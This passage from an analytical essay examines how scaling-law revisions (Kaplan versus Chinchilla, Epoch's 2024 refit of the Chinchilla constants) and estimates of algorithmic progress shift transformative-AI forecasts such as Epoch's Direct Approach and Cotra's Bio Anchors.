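| 0.37 (Kaplan, compute-optimal) | 330x | 4.5 years |
| 0.74 (Kaplan, overfitting) | 11x | 1.9 years |
| 0.80 (Cotra) | 6.3x | 1.4 years |

These figures assume that the old and new rules agree at 10¹¹ parameters. Jacob Hilton did a similar calculation in the comments under a forum post by nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. He found that the new rule would raise the compute requirement tenfold for a transformative model 100,000 times larger than the models of the day. He estimated that this would mean a delay of a few years, to the extent that a forecaster trusts this part of Cotra's model. At 3.6x growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years.

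The result also depends on how much data the forecast originally assumed. Cotra's central estimate was about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With the K of 1,700 from her worked example, such a model needs about 650 trillion data points, or roughly two per parameter. Chinchilla's 20 per parameter is nine times as many, which delays the forecast by 1.7 years. A forum commenter who rebuilt her full probability model got a much larger shift of about 2.5 OOM, or 4.5 years. In that version, a trillion-parameter model initially needed a median of only about 160 billion data points, and the commenter raised this to the 21 trillion tokens that Chinchilla recommends. The change of exponent accounts for only about 0.5 OOM of the shift, and nearly all the rest comes from the higher starting level.

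Cotra had also treated the exponent as uncertain. nostalgebraist noted that her distribution already gave substantial weight to data growing in proportion to parameters or faster, and concluded that Chinchilla mattered less to her forecast than he had first thought. The exponent is still uncertain. If DeepSeek's 0.578 were the true exponent for model size, data would grow as N^0.73, and a forecaster who had raised the data exponent from 0.8 to 1.0 would have moved it in the wrong direction.

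In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that learning to train models more efficiently should not delay a forecast. He argued that laboratories had just learned how to reach any given level of performance with less compute, so timelines ought to get shorter. nostalgebraist agreed about actual timelines, unless laboratories ran short of data, but pointed out that Bio Anchors bases its parameter count on the brain. Its date depends on when developers can afford to train a model that uses enough compute when it runs. If better training makes smaller models more capable, the forecast does not reflect that unless someone lowers the parameter estimate, as Kokotajlo suggested.

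Kokotajlo's argument is persuasive up to a point, because discovering a better split doesn't increase the compute that the old one requires. A laboratory could still train a brain-sized model on the smaller amount of text and get the same model as before. The later date is justified only if that model would fall short of the target ability without the extra data. Whether it would depends on what determines ability, which can't be inferred from either scaling law because both predict only the training loss.

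### Earlier dates when the forecast fixes the loss

A forecaster can instead fix a level of loss and ask how much compute it takes to reach it. A better split then lowers the requirement. Gundlach and colleagues derive the saving by taking the Chinchilla loss formula as true. They calculate the loss that a developer would reach by spending C operations according to Kaplan's rule, then the compute that a developer following Chinchilla's rule would need for the same loss. The ratio of the two is

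M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The gain is negligible at the scale of Kaplan's experiments and grows with compute:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule | Gain from switching | Time saved at 3.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0x | none |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8x | 6 months |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7x | 1.0 year |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 11x | 1.9 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 270x | 4.4 years |

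The lower rows overstate the discovery's practical gain because developers did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule would have given GPT-3 about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which was much closer to the Chinchilla split. With those numbers, the same loss formula gives a gain of about 3x, or ten months. For Gopher the gain is about 4x, or a little over a year. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many of the historical models followed. The 270x for Grok 4 is hypothetical, since it assumes that a laboratory would have trained a model with about 110 trillion parameters on less than a trillion tokens.

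These savings matter most to a forecaster who assumed that laboratories would keep using the old split. A forecaster who extrapolated Kaplan's loss curve needs a second correction, in the opposite direction. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss as proportional to C^(−0.05), with no irreducible loss, although they knew that the curve would eventually have to level off. On that curve, lowering the loss from 2.5 to 2.0 takes about 87 times as much compute. On the Chinchilla curve, which levels off at 1.69, it takes about 500 times as much. If compute grows 3.6x a year, the difference adds 1.4 years, more than the ten months that a better split would have saved GPT-3. The two teams used different text and different tokens, so their loss values are not strictly comparable, but with an irreducible loss, the last improvements always take more compute than a pure power law predicts.

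## The faulty third Chinchilla fit and Epoch's Direct Approach

The Chinchilla curve that levels off at a loss of 1.69 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, which fitted one formula to all their training runs. The formula is useful because it predicts the loss for any model size and any amount of text, including combinations that waste compute. But the team's fitting program stopped too early, and some of the constants were well off. Researchers at Epoch AI found the problem in 2024, after Epoch had used the published constants to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Correcting the constants lowers the forecast's compute requirement by a factor of about 400.

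### The loss formula

The formula has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fit predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast the last two terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, the last two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94.

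### A refit from a published figure

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce these values without access to the original data. Hoffmann and colleagues had plotted their runs by model size and compute, with the colour of each point showing its loss. The plot was a vector graphic, so the file contained the coordinates and colour of every point. Besiroglu and colleagues used these to recover 245 runs. The colour scale has only 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They excluded five runs in which the model was trained on very little text for its size and had an unusually high loss, then fitted the same formula to the other 240.

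| Constant | Published value | Refitted value | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for β runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.41 and excludes the published value. The interval for E also excludes its published value. The changes in A and α are small relative to their standard errors.

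The original paper already contained signs that the fit was faulty. At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods and the refit give about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. The published intervals were also suspiciously narrow. For the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times wider. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the published one would take 2,500 times as many runs as the refit used, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

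Two mistakes explain the discrepancy. First, Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps barely reduce the error. Averaging made the error so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped too early when they refitted resampled data to calculate the intervals, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the resampled fits looked almost identical. Second, they rounded β to 0.28. A comment in the paper's source file gives it as 0.2849, and the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

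Sebastien Borgeaud, one of the lead authors on DeepMind's team, publicly confirmed the first mistake, explaining that averaging the errors had caused the early stop and the narrow intervals.

Besiroglu and colleagues probably extracted the model sizes correctly, although *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a blog post checking their replication, reports that the sizes were off by about 10% because of misplaced labels on the size axis. The analyst who wrote it had used a dashed line on the plot as a reference point, assuming that it marked 40 billion parameters. After an exchange with Besiroglu and Erdil, the analyst found from a second plot that the line is at 39.554 billion, which is enough to produce the 10% difference. Besiroglu and colleagues' axis positions imply exactly the same value. The dispute makes little difference, since the analyst's sizes give the same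 exponents to two decimal places.

Reanalysing a paper's own data requires fewer resources than any other form of replication. Besiroglu and colleagues trained no models, yet they found an error that others had carried into their own work. But they could check only how the constants were estimated from the data. If the training runs had been flawed, as Kaplan's were by the fixed warm-up, a refit would have reproduced the flaw.

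Agreement with the paper's first two methods is only limited reassurance, because all three methods use DeepMind's own runs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also finds that the second method, which fits parabolas to the loss at each compute budget, introduces systematic biases even in simulated data without noise.

The model sizes were uncertain too. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the sizes printed in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' dimensions. They refitted the formula with three versions of the sizes and found no meaningful change in the constants or in the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes A but not α. When they instead shifted every model's size by up to 40 million parameters in either direction,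 which distorts the smallest models most, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

### What it costs to lower the loss

A forecaster needs to know how the loss falls with compute when developers split it well. With C = 6ND fixed, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best model size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of text as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either one back into its term gives the same result:

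reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154. The compute needed is therefore proportional to the reducible loss to the power −6.5, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. With the refitted values, the exponent is 0.178, the power is −5.6, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

Whether the refit moves a forecast earlier or later depends on how the forecast states its target loss. The refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. A total loss of 1.9 takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the published curve and 15 times as much on the refitted one, because 1.9 is now much closer to the floor. A total loss of 1.8 takes about 10²⁶ FLOP on the published curve and is impossible on the refitted one. A forecaster who had fixed a total loss should therefore move the date later. Epoch AI instead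 fixed a distance above the floor, which takes less compute on the refitted curve, so its date should move earlier.

### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to turn the loss formula into a compute requirement. Epoch AI calls it the Direct Approach because it extrapolates from the performance of language models, whereas Bio Anchors starts from the brain. It assumes, for example, that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good as the scientists at producing them. A model might also do excellent science in a recognisably inhuman way, so the approach gives an upper bound on the compute required.

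In theory, the loss, which is an amount of information per token measured in nats, is the sum of two quantities. One is the unpredictability of the text itself, which Barnett and Besiroglu identify with E. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and they identify it with the reducible loss. This divergence is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell whether a human or the model wrote the text.

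The judge starts at even odds and reads until reaching 90% confidence. On average this takes 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats of evidence. The number of tokens an ideal judge needs is therefore 1.76 divided by the reducible loss. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.246 on the published formula, so the judge needs about 7 tokens.

People are worse at this than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they update on the evidence more slowly by a constant factor, the slowdown:

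tokens a human judge needs = slowdown × 1.76 / reducible loss

Epoch AI's median for the slowdown is 53, so a human expert would need about 380 tokens of Chinchilla's writing, or a few paragraphs. This number of tokens is called the model's k-performance. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts the k-performance needed for transformative AI between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval), with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four scientific papers of average length.

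At those medians, the reducible loss has to fall to 53 × 1.76 / 21,000, or about 0.0044, roughly 1/56 of Chinchilla's. By the published formula, reaching that loss takes about 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of the time.

Epoch AI then lowered the probability of small requirements, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also moved the whole distribution two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, because an upper bound probably overstates the true requirement. Finally, it projected spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, ran the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, and recorded the year in which effective compute passed the requirement. The median year was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. The probability of transformative AI was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

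### How far the refit moves the forecast

Epoch AI does not seem to have updated this forecast. The interactive model still uses the published exponents, and its last logged change was in March 2024, a month before the refit appeared. When Besiroglu and colleagues announced the refit, they listed Epoch's own upper bound on compute among the results that relied on the faulty values, and said many such results might need revision. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE, a later Epoch model, went back to the Bio Anchors method for its compute requirement.

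The effect on the requirement is easy to calculate at the median slowdown and k-performance, before Epoch's two adjustments:

| Constants | Exponent | Compute to halve the reducible loss | Requirement (log₁₀ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.154 | 91x | 35.1 |
| Published, unrounded | 0.155 | 88x | 34.8 |
| Refit, 240 runs | 0.178 | 49x | 32.5 |
| Refit, all 245 runs | 0.196 | 35x | 31.1 |

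The refit lowers the requirement by 2.6 OOM. A little over half comes from the steeper slope, and the rest from the higher floor, which means Chinchilla starts with less reducible loss. The last row gives reason to doubt the precision of the corrected number. Besiroglu and colleagues had good reason to leave out the five odd runs, but putting them back lowers the requirement by another 1.3 OOM, half as much as the correction.

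The number of years that 2.6 OOM represents depends on how fast effective compute is growing as it nears the requirement. In Epoch's interactive model, the adjustment for the upper bound shrinks the shift to 1.9 OOM. The model's largest training run in 2023 used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the adjusted requirement is about 10³² FLOP, so a median of 2029 implies growth of about 1.1 OOM a year. At that rate, the refit brings the median forward by less than two years, to 2027. The true shift would be somewhat smaller, because a lower requirement puts more probability on AI having already arrived, and that probability has to be ruled out.

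Convergence Analysis, a research group, found a much larger shift when it reran the original paper's Python notebook with both sets of constants for *Now THIS is forecasting*, published in May 2024. The median arrival date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of it arriving by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. If a drop of two OOM brings the date forward ten years, growth over that period is only 0.2 OOM a year. That is a fifth of today's pace, probably because growth in these models slows once spending reaches a fixed share of the world economy and algorithms approach their assumed limit. The same correction therefore shifts a forecast in the 2050s by a decade, but a forecast of 2029 by less than two years. Convergence Analysis cautioned that the notebook differs from the interactive model and that its results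 are not an updated forecast.

Other inputs matter more than the scaling law. The slowdown and the k-performance both enter the calculation through the required loss, so an error in either is raised to the power 6.5 (or 5.6 after the refit). If the model has to fool its judge for ten times as long, the requirement rises by 6.5 OOM. Convergence Analysis tried several such changes in the interactive model, which then gave a median of 2033. The table shows their results alongside how much each change shifts the requirement at the median, again before Epoch's adjustments.

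| Change | Shift in requirement | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted constants (notebook) | −2.6 OOM | 2054 to 2044 |
| Slowdown of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | +2.5 OOM | 2033 to 2039 |
| Text ten times as long | +6.5 OOM | 2033 to 2057 |
| Slowdown of 2–5 | +8.0 OOM | 2033 to 2076 |

Epoch polled its staff for values of the slowdown. The middle 70% of the resulting distribution runs from about 10 to 290, a spread of nearly 10 orders of magnitude in compute on the published formula. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow this range. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, and the researchers would compare their speed with the ideal judge's.

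Epoch drew α and β with a standard deviation of 0.05, far larger than the original paper's published intervals implied, which puts the refitted β only 1.7 standard deviations from the old value. Even that standard deviation may be too small for an extrapolation this long. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four real sets of training runs, including the data recovered from the Chinchilla figure, and searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the compute needed for a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, as in DeepMind's case, but in a simulated example two nearly perfect fits still differed by a factor of 75. A factor of 300 is only 2.5 OOM, whereas the Direct Approach extends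 the curve 9 to 11 OOM beyond Chinchilla.

### Objections and replies

Barnett introduced the approach in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* and raised several objections to it there. He thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he considered the existing models probably worse. More than a year before he helped refit the Hoffmann scaling law, he also wrote that he wouldn't put too much trust in it.

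One of his worries was that a model's loss may be a poor measure of its abilities. A commenter answered that losses calculated from the Chinchilla formula correlate well with scores on MMLU. This is some evidence that loss reflects ability, but a correlation among existing models doesn't show what a model with a loss 0.0044 above the floor could do.

Several readers doubted that a formula fitted to internet text could describe scientific work. Barnett agreed that the two might scale differently and said he had no better data. One reader added that a new discovery goes beyond all earlier papers, so the method might only measure how well a model rehashes what is known. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches. He added that models such as GPT-3.5 already wrote new poems without copying their training text. Such poems show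 that models can recombine what they have learned, but a poem is much easier to get right than a discovery.

Another commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that science requires experiments as well as text, and Barnett conceded this. He said the method forecasts when models can reason like people over long sequences, and he found it questionable to assume transformative AI would follow directly. A forecaster who accepts the compute requirement might therefore still add years for laboratories, equipment and adoption.

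In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to how the approach models the human judge. He argued that judges who knew they were slow to update could correct for it, and that real people also misread evidence, which a constant slowdown doesn't account for. He also noted that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that reveals the text isn't human, like an image generator that draws a bad hand. He still called the approach elegant and recommended publication, provided that readers understood the result as an upper bound that depends on the scaling law continuing to hold.

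The hardest objection to answer came from a commenter, who argued that E is only the limit for one type of model trained on one dataset and need not reflect the unpredictability of language. Barnett accepted this for the published fit, but said that E would approach the true unpredictability if the models were general enough. He added that real models fall short, partly because they can read only a limited amount of text at once. Any gap between E and the true unpredictability counts against the forecast, because a judge could use whatever the model fails to learn, however low its reducible loss. Even a small gap matters, since the forecast requires a model within about 0.0044 nats of perfect prediction. The standard error of E in the refit is much larger, at 0.03, and correcting the fit moved E by 0.12.

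## Six image classifiers and the Bio Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra wrote Bio Anchors, a forecast of transformative AI, for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It took its rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which six models determined the trend. The study's rate was too slow for frontier AI, and Cotra lowered it further before using it. Either error alone would have moved the forecast date several years later.

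### From biology to a date

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her method, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains with diagrams, treats compute as the key bottleneck. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then used trends in compute prices, willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress to project when a developer could afford that much.

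Each of Cotra's six anchors is an analogy that suggests a compute requirement. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a human brain performs during childhood, and the evolution anchor uses the computation animals' nervous systems performed over all of evolution. Three neural network anchors use Cotra's brain-based formula and differ in their horizon, meaning how long the model must work before it gets a useful learning signal. The Chinchilla result raised that formula's data requirement. The genome anchor takes its parameter count from the size of the human genome and assumes a long horizon.

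Cotra gave each anchor a weight, a rate at which better algorithms would lower its requirement, and a limit on the total reduction:

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Maximum reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOM |
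| Long-horizon network | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOM |

Cotra left 10% of the probability outside the six anchors. The combined distribution runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, and the median date is about 2052, according to Matthew Barnett's summary in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the Bio Anchors report, Cotra wrote that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and had not pinned down many of the inputs. In the report itself, she said she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component.

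### What the six models showed

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown. The paper measures how much compute later image classifiers needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet, which it defines as reaching 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

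"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" compared 16 models, mostly by retraining open-source versions. It calculated each model's training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the data needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Ten models never held the record for efficiency, and two of those needed more compute than AlexNet. The other six formed the trend, starting with AlexNet. GoogLeNet (2014) was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, MobileNet (2017) 11 times, two versions of ShuffleNet (2017 and 2018) 21 and 25 times, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times. EfficientNet needed 4 passes through the data, compared with AlexNet's 90, and about half as many operations on each pass.

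A line through the six points gives a halving time of 16 months, or an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year. The paper reports no confidence interval, but some of its checks indicate how much the estimate depends on training choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x, or about 1.6x a year. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule for the newer models, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold with little effect on final accuracy.

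The halving time was nearly the same when they raised the target from AlexNet's accuracy to that of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier. Other tasks gave much faster rates:

| Task and target | Fall in compute | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet level | 44x | 7 years | 16 months |
| Images, ResNet-50 level | 10x | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, Seq2Seq level | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
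| Translation, GNMT level | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero level | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five level | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota results came from single research groups over short periods. The translation results were more relevant to a forecast about large language models. Their six-month halving time equals a 4x improvement per year, which is closer than the image figure to the later estimate of about 3x per year for language models. But each translation result compares only two models, and the newer model was the transformer both times, the design behind today's language models. A comparison that ends at an unusually large breakthrough tends to overstate the normal pace.

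### Two errors in the same direction

Hernandez and Brown thought that their 44x estimate probably understated progress. Their method measures progress only after a system has reached a given level of performance, so it leaves out the advances that made that level possible. They suggested that matching AlphaGo by scaling up the Atari-playing program DQN could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They had also left out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips, and had done little to tune the newer models to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly.

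Cotra worried that the figure was too fast for her purpose. Researchers can optimise an image classifier directly against a clear benchmark, but nobody had a transformative model to optimise, so progress towards one would have to come from techniques developed for other tasks. Such a model might also require advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She therefore lengthened the halving time from 16 months to between 2 and 3.5 years.

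Cotra also had a second-hand summary of Katja Grace's 2013 study of six areas of computing, mostly outside machine learning. The summary gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra's range starts near the middle of that one and extends past 36 months.

| Estimate | Halving time | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's range | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4x | 0.09–0.15 |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | 1.7x | 0.23 |
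| Later language-model estimate | 7.6 months | 3x | 0.48 |

Cotra's adjustment would have lowered the growth rate even if she had started from a better source. Going from 16 months to 2.5 years, near the middle of her range, multiplies the halving time by about 1.9. The same adjustment would have turned a correct 7.6 months into about 14 months, or 1.8x a year. Using Hernandez and Brown's 16 months unchanged would have given 1.7x a year. Either mistake alone therefore loses about half the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude.

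Cotra's reasons for caution were sensible, but she had no data on how large the adjustment should be. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way. Hernandez and Brown had given reasons to do so, but those reasons don't show how large the adjustment should be either. A forecaster who can't tell which correction is larger has more reason to widen the range in both directions than to move the central estimate.

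*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, used a second method and found a faster rate even for image classifiers, with a halving time of about 9 months. They fitted a statistical model of performance instead of retraining models to one fixed accuracy, and this also captured improvements in the software that runs networks on chips. Their 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 25 months, which is equivalent to between 10x and 1.4x a year. It includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and, barely, the fastest of Cotra's assumptions. The two papers are therefore statistically consistent, but a forecaster who had seen that interval in 2020 would have had little reason to treat 16 months as precise.

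Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), where he argues that AlexNet's level was an easy target by 2019. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, but plenty remained for harder tasks. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many innovations help more at larger scales. It also makes any single rate harder to interpret because, as *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out, the result depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the reference.

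### What the rate does to the date

Alexander describes Bio Anchors as a forecast about crossing roughly 12 OOM. If physical compute grows 3.6x (0.56 OOM) a year, the rate he takes from Epoch AI, and algorithms improve at Cotra's rate of 1.3x a year, the total is 0.67 OOM a year. The next table shows how long 12 OOM would take at several rates, with and without the 3 OOM limit that Cotra set for her most heavily weighted anchor.

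| Algorithmic progress | Years, no limit | Years, 3 OOM limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Cotra) | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 1.7x (Hernandez and Brown, images) | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| 3.0x (later language-model estimate) | 11.6 | 16.2 |
| 4.0x (Hernandez and Brown, translation) | 10.4 | 16.2 |

If we count from 2020 without a limit, the first three rates give dates of about 2038, 2035 and 2032. Cotra's adjustment accounts for 2.7 years of the 6.3-year difference between the first and third dates, and the paper's figure accounts for the other 3.6.

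The limit greatly reduces the effect of the correction. If algorithms can contribute only 3 OOM, physical compute has to supply the other 9, which takes 16.2 years however fast algorithms reach their limit. Replacing 1.3x with 3x but keeping the limit would move the forecast earlier by less than two years. At 3x a year, algorithms contribute 2 OOM in a little over four years and 3 OOM in a little over six. If that rate is right and applies to Cotra's anchors, progress since 2020 has already passed her lowest limits and nearly reached the 3 OOM one. Her limits therefore mattered as much as her halving times, which have received most of the discussion.

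At Cotra's algorithmic rate, the example gives 2038, while her own forecast gives 2052 because it has physical compute growing more slowly. The algorithmic rate matters more when physical compute grows slowly. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, physical compute would grow only 1.4x a year once developers could no longer increase their spending. At that pace, the last 3 OOM would take 11.5 years if algorithms improved 1.3x a year and 4.8 years if they improved 3x. If physical compute kept growing 3.6x a year, those times would fall to 4.5 and 2.9 years. An error in the algorithmic rate that shifts the forecast by about a year and a half during a spending boom can therefore shift it by nearly seven years afterward.

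### Later runs of the model

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reran Bio Anchors with his own inputs. His best guess for the algorithmic halving time was 1.3 to 1.6 years, close to Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted 16 months. The median forecast moved from 2052 to 2036. But he also cut the compute a model needs relative to the brain by 1.5 orders of magnitude and shifted weight away from the evolution and genome anchors. He assumed that compute would get cheaper more slowly than Cotra did, which pushed the median later. The 16-year shift therefore reflects several judgements combined.

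Hobbhahn did not fully accept the result. His own median at the time was 2041, because he wanted to allow for wars, pandemics and other events outside the model. By the end of 2023 he had moved it to 2030 or earlier.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the AI-driven research speed-up in Davidson's 2023 model with moving the median from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson's default rate of algorithmic progress was still low. In the interactive version, research inputs grew 18% a year plus population growth, and each doubling of inputs produced 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.25 a year.

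In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth rates into Davidson's model, and the forecast moved to about 2030. Alexander presents this as the result of correcting the growth rates. Crox, however, made two changes, and he reported what each did to the interactive model, which had originally given 2040:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
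| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone moved the date by eight years, more than the faster growth did. Crox had guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's framework, about six orders of magnitude of effective compute separate a system that can do 1% of tasks from one that can do them all. Starting from the estimated effective compute of the 2024 systems, Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence. His mean date of 2030 also allowed for growth to slow, and his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035.

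Crox and Alexander also disagree about how far growth had been underestimated. Crox has effective compute growing 2.5x a year in the original model and 12x in Epoch's data. Alexander gives 3.6x and 10.7x. Separating physical compute from algorithms explains most of the difference:

| Figure | Physical compute | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings, in Crox's account | 2.0x | 1.25x | 2.5x |
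| Cotra and Davidson, in Alexander's account | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x |
| Epoch AI, in Alexander's account | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x |
| Epoch AI, in Crox's account | 4x | 3x | 12x |

The 2.0x and 2.8x come from dividing the totals by the algorithmic rates. Davidson's settings support the lower figure. In them, world output grew 3% a year, the share of output spent on chips grew 19%, and the share of chips used for training grew about 55%. These multiply to 1.9x a year, and slowly improving hardware adds a little more. Alexander's 2.8x is consistent with Cotra's assumption that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years (1.32x a year) if spending grows about 2.1x a year. Alexander uses 3.6 for both the old forecasters' total and Epoch's physical compute alone.

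The two accounts nearly agree about algorithms, so they differ mainly on how well the old models predicted physical compute. Algorithms explain about three quarters of the shortfall in orders of magnitude per year on Alexander's figures, and just over half on Crox's. Correcting the growth rates in the interactive model moved its forecast by five to six years, so algorithmic progress probably accounts for about three of the ten years between the 2040 and 2030 forecasts. This division is rough because the effects interact, but it attributes most of the revision to other inputs.

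### Uncertainty in the wrong place

Cotra spread her compute requirement over 26 orders of magnitude but gave each trend a fixed path. Barnett pointed out that the final distribution therefore left out uncertainty about the trends, and that including it would have made the distribution much wider. He doubted that the model should narrow anyone's uncertainty about AI timelines by much.

After finding this weakness, Barnett concentrated on the price of compute. Cotra had assumed that it would halve every 2.5 years, while a recent estimate was closer to 3.5 years. He gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic, and suggested similar caution about anything that depends on hardware, possibly including algorithmic progress. The two price trends differ by 0.034 orders of magnitude a year. The difference between 1.3x and 3x annual algorithmic progress is 0.36, about ten times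 as large and in the opposite direction. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty thickens both the early and late tails of a distribution, and should therefore raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, objected to changing the hardware trend on its own. He expected developers to put more effort into software and specialised chips if hardware improved slowly. Barnett answered that slower hardware progress would also leave researchers with less compute for testing new ideas. This disagreement matters for sensitivity analyses that change one input at a time, because they assume the other inputs stay fixed. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, hardware and algorithms can both improve more slowly than forecast, and the errors add up.

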